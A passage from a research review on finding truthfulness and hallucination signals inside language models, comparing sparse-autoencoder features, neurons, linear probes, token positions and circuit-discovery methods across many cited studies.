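In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 data sets, most unrelated to truth. One came from TruthfulQA, and another was about whether answers to science questions were correct. For each data set, they ranked the features of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the residual stream, including logistic regression.

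They chose the best method for each data set on separate validation data, to avoid favouring a method that scored well on the test questions by chance. They did this once with the feature probes among the candidates and once without. The feature probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 data sets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. The feature probes also gave no meaningful advantage with very few training examples or very unequal classes, and in direct comparisons they did no better than logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong.

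Feature probes looked better when they could use every token of a text instead of only the last. They then beat the ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 percent of data sets, up from 2.2 percent. But once the researchers gave the ordinary probes access to all tokens as well, the figure dropped to 8.7 percent. (These percentages would fit 9, 1 and 4 data sets out of 46, so they rest on few cases.)

Individual features also turned out to be narrower than they seemed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. Another distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, mainly by responding to punctuation, since the ChatGPT texts ended in a period more often. A supposed truth feature or an ordinary probe could rely on a similar accidental pattern in the data.

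These results are averages over many kinds of task, so they don't rule out an advantage for truthfulness in particular. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability (whether a model has what it needs to answer a question), which is closer to truthfulness. They used autoencoders with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2. They looked for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

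At layer 31, the best features reached about 80 percent accuracy on new SQuAD questions, while a linear probe on the residual stream reached about 90 percent. The comparison is uneven because the probe fits a weight for every coordinate of the stream, while a classifier using a single feature fits only a scale and a cut-off.

Neither approach transferred reliably. Both did well on equations, some of which were unanswerable because they contained an undefined variable. The SQuAD features did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about the ages of famous and unknown people, a few features worked well, while the linear probe did badly. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each data set separately, they found good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the age questions as early as layer 20, but these were not the features they had selected using SQuAD. Combining several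 SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other data sets it did no better than the best single feature.

So the autoencoder had learned useful features for the new tasks, but the usual search method failed to find them. This is a practical problem for any claim to have found "the" truth feature, because the search depends on labelled examples from some domain and may return a feature that works only there.

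### Larger dictionaries split and recombine features

Heindrich and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several specific features in a larger one. Leask and colleagues examined what happens as the number of features grows, and asked whether autoencoders find "canonical units", a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

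They compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 features. In a procedure they call stitching, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructed activations better, the feature had added information it lacked, and if it did worse, the feature duplicated something already there. Features whose directions had a cosine below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller autoencoder mostly improved reconstruction. The smallest GPT-2 autoencoder was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest fell into this group, including one for the phrase "make sure".

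Large dictionaries have a different fault, caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square", each of length 1. Two separate features would rebuild a blue square with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them would need an activation of √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41. An autoencoder with spare features will therefore tend to learn the combination, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. Similarly, a large dictionary might contain one feature for true statements about cities and another for true statements about animals, but none for truth in general.

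To test whether such combinations occur, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described 49,152 features using 2,304 more basic ones, about four per feature. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the feature directions. The parts also closely resembled features that a small autoencoder learns directly from the model's activations.

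So no single dictionary size was correct for all purposes, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several for each task. They did not study truthfulness, but their result affects how to interpret experiments on it. A count such as "sixteen features" is meaningful only for a particular autoencoder. In a dictionary eight times as large, the same directions might be spread over more features, or mixed with others. Tiwari and colleagues used a single size, so their ranking of features may not hold for a different dictionary.

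### The case for returning to neurons

If learned features have no natural size either, there is one less reason to prefer them to neurons. In 2026, several researchers raised a larger challenge, arguing that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than the field had believed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

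Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote some of the studies that made polysemantic neurons famous, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation, so each neuron counts as two units. Counting the poles separately suits gated blocks, where a neuron can write in either direction along its value vector.

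In Cammarata's view, most of the remaining mixtures are offshoots of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The old image model's late layers were messy for a different reason, its architecture. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports a new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. Both images contain a pointed, V-shaped outline, and the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

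Cammarata acknowledges that the number of clean neurons depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are considered. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the studies led by Leask and Kantamneni, objected that the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata's team could interpret 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and that Cammarata now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 percent, based on a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The tools and the standard have both changed, so the increase can't be credited to either one.

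*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements from Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast. The descriptions worked best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

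Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, made a related case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

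Neither Cammarata's audit nor these findings test whether a neuron separates true statements from false ones. The nearest evidence is Shone and Dunlap's work on how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Correct answers could therefore depend on different neurons for each subject, with no neuron for truth itself. That would fit the word lists for TruthV's best neurons, which had no obvious connection with truth. But it would not explain why one direction can separate true from false statements across many subjects.

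Even clean neurons might not show where truthfulness is located. The evidence for them is strongest when neurons fire strongly, but the activation of TruthV's best neuron for one data set differed only slightly between right and wrong answers to the same question. Many such small differences could add up to a usable truth signal without appearing in any neuron's description, and removing them might hardly change prediction loss on ordinary text.

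In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as practical tools, selecting them by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their outputs. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Researchers could apply the same procedure to truthfulness by picking neurons whose descriptions mention truth, error or doubt, and comparing them with a probe and with random neurons from the same layers.

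## Different routes to the same truth signal

Most of the experiments so far, whatever the size of the parts they study, average over a whole data set, and some also add up a part's effects over token positions. Averaging and summing can both hide a part whose effects cancel out across examples or positions. Suppose a head raises the model's preference for the true answer by 5 units at the subject of a sentence and lowers it by 5 at the last token. Its total is zero, so it seems unimportant. Summing can also rank a head that adds 0.5 at each of 20 positions, for a total of 10, above one that adds 8 at a single crucial position.

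Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect of letting a connection's positive and negative scores at different positions cancel. They tested GPT-2 small on a task unrelated to truth, working out which of two people received something. They ranked the connections between the model's parts twice, once with cancellation and once using absolute values. The top 1 percent of the two rankings differed in 17.1 percent of their entries, compared with 3.9 percent when they used one method on different samples of the data. On a second task, keeping the positions separate let them reproduce the model's behaviour about as well with far fewer connections.

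### The token that contains the answer

The choice of token also matters for probes. Vicidomini's choice of the final period suits short, complete statements, but a long reply may end far from its answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer questions freely, so a reply might read "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They trained probes at the exact answer, here "Hartford", as well as at the positions earlier studies used. A token belongs to the exact answer if changing it would change whether the reply is correct. Another language model identified these tokens.

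The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong answers, with the best layer chosen separately for each position. WinoBias tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to.

| Token | Mistral-7B-Instruct: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
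| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.18. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model generated its response, peaked at the exact answer and rose again slightly towards the end.

*Detection Without Correction* seems to conflict with this pattern, because its probes did best before the model had written anything. In Pythia-1.4B, the AUC fell from 0.663 at that point to 0.580 four tokens later. Of the seven models, only this one had a drop that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The study compared only the first five positions, which may not coincide with the answer, so it supports the early part of the pattern but provides little evidence about the rest.

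The last token can also be a poor place to read the signal because a model may ramble or repeat itself after giving its answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore uses the last token of the first sentence, which avoids having to find the exact answer. Averaging over all tokens is a risky alternative. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions for various concepts at the last token, then applied them to every token and took the mean or maximum score. This was significantly worse than reading only the last token in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly better.

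Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, removed different parts of the text from the input of a detector for Qwen3.5-9B and retrained it each time. Removing the answer tokens lowered AUC the most, by about 0.02 when the model had a supplied text to consult and 0.01 when it did not. Removing the question or the supplied text lowered it by at most 0.006. The question may still matter, because attention has already carried information from it into the activations at the answer. To find out where the signal came from, researchers have to block that transfer.

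### Blocking the route from the question

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that steered query projections, did this in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* with 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA (questions about both famous and obscure entities) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). For each data set, they trained linear probes on 2,000 examples to detect the model's wrong answers, then tested them on another 2,000.

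They had GPT-4o mark the tokens that matter most in each question and answer. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "South Carolina" and "capital", and in the answer, "Columbia". They first estimated how much the probe depends on attention between these tokens with a saliency score:

S(i, j) = |A(i, j) · ∂L/∂A(i, j)|

Here A(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to an earlier token j, averaged over heads after the calculation, and L is the probe's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is. A high score means a small proportional change in the attention weight would change the loss a lot. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the scores for attention from answer tokens to question tokens formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign of two mechanisms.

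The clusters are weak evidence by themselves, because the score also depends on how confident the probe is. For this kind of loss, the derivative contains the factor p − z, where p is the probe's probability and z is the correct label, 0 or 1. If z is 1, the score is 50 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, even if the question matters equally. Some of the examples near zero may be ones the probe classifies correctly with high confidence.

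The main experiment avoids this problem by intervening. For a probe at layer k, the researchers zeroed all attention from later tokens to the marked question tokens in layers 1 to k. They called an example question-anchored if this flipped the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. At every layer they probed, the probe's probability changed substantially for question-anchored examples and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Blocking attention to randomly chosen question tokens had a much smaller effect, which was similar in both groups.

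The groups differ partly because they are defined by whether the verdict flipped. Even if dependence on the question varied smoothly, dividing it at a cutoff would produce two groups. Whether the verdict flips also doesn't reliably reflect the size of the change in probability. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the verdict, while a larger drop from 0.99 to 0.60 does not.

Luo and colleagues therefore tested the groups in two other ways. In token patching, they took correctly answered questions and replaced the subject with one from another question, leaving the answer unchanged. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored examples, and replacing random tokens had less effect. They also ran the model on the answer without any question, which changed the probe's output substantially for question-anchored examples and very little for the others.

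These tests show that the sorting does not depend on one way of removing the question, but not that the probe checks the answer against the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that detectors can score well by recognising features of the question alone, such as how hard it is. Correctly answered questions tend to have well-known subjects, and a random replacement will on average be more obscure, so patching could flip the verdict by changing how well known the subject is. Replacing each subject with an equally famous one would separate the two explanations.

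It is also unclear what the probe uses in answer-anchored examples. If a reply begins "The capital of South Carolina is", it still contains the subject even when the question is blocked or missing. The wording of the answer could also show that it is a guess.

### Familiar questions and separate probes

The models answered question-anchored examples more accurately than answer-anchored ones and less often responded that they could not answer. On PopQA, the question-anchored examples were also about more popular entities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the truth signal depends on the question when a model has stored the relevant fact and on the answer when it has not.

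The way the groups are defined could partly explain their link with accuracy, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If blocking the question pushes most verdicts towards "wrong", the verdicts that flip will mostly be those that started as "right", and those answers will be correct more often because the probe works. However, a second classifier predicted an example's group from the unmodified activations with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.93 in three models. It would probably have done better if the groups merely reflected the first probe's verdicts, which come from the same kind of activations. Luo and colleagues describe this result as self-awareness, but it shows only that a classifier can predict the group from the activations.

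They then trained one probe on each group and combined the two:

p = πp_Q + (1 − π)p_A

where π is the predicted probability that the example is question-anchored. A second method keeps a single probe but strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question, by trained amounts that depend on π. The table shows the AUC for Llama-3-8B.

| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
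|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| Group probes, random weighting | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.799 | 0.666 |
| Group probes, weighted by predicted group | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.791 |

Across six models and four data sets, the group probes raised the AUC by 0.027 on average, and adjusting attention raised it by 0.052. Combining two ordinary probes accounts for only about 0.004 of the group probes' gain. But neither comparison isolates the benefit of the groups. Two probes with a variable weighting can produce a curved boundary, which a small neural network could do without groups, and adjusting attention adds trained parameters for every head.

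### Wrong answers that resemble recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by how the model produces them rather than by how a probe responds to them. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago may be relying on the same association it uses to correctly answer where he lived. If so, its internal activity could look like correct recall.

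The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. If the change was above the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

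They next disrupted the activations at the name, the attention from the name to the last token, and the activations at the last token, one layer or group of layers at a time. Correct answers and associated hallucinations showed nearly the same pattern. Both were sensitive to disrupting the name's activations in early layers, the attention in middle layers, and the last token's activations in late layers. Unassociated hallucinations depended much less on the name.

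Cheang and colleagues point out that the attention result is expected, because they used attention blocking to define the classes. They regard the other two interventions as independent support. That seems fair for the last token but less so for the name, since an output that depends on attention to the name will usually also depend on the activations there.

Measurements made without intervening on the model support the same conclusion. In layers 10 to 15, the vectors at the name were about 5 percent shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, while those for associated hallucinations had nearly the same length. By layer 25, the last-token activations of different examples had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but 0.5 among unassociated ones. This higher similarity is expected if the model makes little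 use of the name, because its activations then vary less between prompts.

The classes remain slightly uneven because Cheang and colleagues did not split the correct answers. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so many of these must fall below it and depend on the name less than any associated hallucination does.

They trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error, with these AUCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

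| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In the last row, a count of Wikipedia page views, which uses neither the answer nor the model, detects unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe. For the least popular people, 94 percent of the answers were unassociated hallucinations, so a probe can do well by recognising obscure names. Popularity doesn't help detect associated hallucinations, and the best probe's score drops to 0.69. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.72, so the activations do contain some information about correctness beyond whether the model is recalling something.

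A pooled score would hide this weakness. Associated hallucinations are 16 percent of the errors, so a detector using last-token activations, with an AUC of 0.69 on these errors and 0.93 on the rest, would score about 0.89 on the natural mixture (0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93).

The similarity also limits how well a model can be trained to refuse. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to refuse on unassociated hallucinations and keep its correct answers. On new prompts, it refused on 82 percent of unassociated hallucinations but only 28 percent of associated ones, about the same as the 29.5 percent for prompts it had answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse on associated hallucinations instead, it refused on only 33 percent of new ones.

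Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, without sorting errors by attention. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a surname determined certain facts with probability ρ. As ρ rose, linear probes and other detectors got worse, and at 0.9 most of them did poorly. In two larger models answering real questions, detection was barely better than chance when the entities in the question and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

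Such errors can sometimes be detected. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions it could get wrong even though it could supply both of the facts needed. Three detectors based on activations had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.73.

Orgad and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used a probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 points for some types of question, including those on which Mistral-7B-Instruct usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. Part of the gain on those questions is automatic, because the model's usual answer to them is wrong by definition. But the probe's position may also matter. Orgad and colleagues probed the model at the exact answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues seem to have probed it at the end of the prompt, before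 it had written a name.

### Sorting examples before dividing components

An earlier study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), divides factual errors differently. In one kind, early feed-forward blocks retrieve too little about the subject. In the other, they retrieve enough, but later attention fails to select the right answer. An experiment that averages over both kinds will implicate both types of block, even if each error involves only one. This could contribute to the disagreement over whether attention or feed-forward blocks matter more.

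Looking at smaller units doesn't necessarily separate the routes. Suppose a head outputs +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones when the signal comes through the question, but 0 for both when it comes from the answer. If the two cases are equally common, the head's AUC is 0.875, because it ranks a true answer above a false one except when both get 0. Such ties happen a quarter of the time and count as half correct. A head that is moderately informative on every example could have the same AUC. Splitting the head into its coordinates can't recover a signal it lacks on half of the examples, but scoring the two kinds of example separately gives AUCs of 1.0 and 0.5. If the head instead output −1 for true answers and +1 for false ones when the signal comes from the answer, its overall AUC would be 0.5, and a search based on that score would discard it.

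Finer units do help if each mechanism has its own parts. If two heads each handled one route, for example, a measurement of the whole attention block would mix them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* does not show whether heads divide the routes this way. Both groups appeared whether the probes read attention or feed-forward outputs, so choosing one type of block did not separate them. The saliency scores were averaged over heads, so they could not reveal differences between individual heads.

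*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrated the problem on tasks unrelated to truth. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits, sets of connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when the rest are disabled. A score of 1 means full reproduction and 0 means none. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on remembering which object was in which box. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 and 0.70. Of its connections, 15 percent came only from the addition circuit and 55 percent only from the box circuit, so its high scores did not show that the two tasks share one mechanism. The researchers therefore group examples by which connections matter for each before they search for circuits.

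Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed, but most of their connections worked across frequencies, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of circuit performance. To show that two groups of inputs use different mechanisms, researchers therefore have to test each group's circuit or probe on the other group.

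For truthfulness, the closest result comes from weighting the two group probes at random, which often gives the wrong probe too much influence. On PopQA, random weighting lowered Llama-3-8B's AUC from 0.921 to 0.755, below the 0.887 of a single ordinary probe. This suggests that the groups need different directions. However, random weights also add noise whenever the two probes disagree, so applying each probe only to the other group would be a cleaner test.
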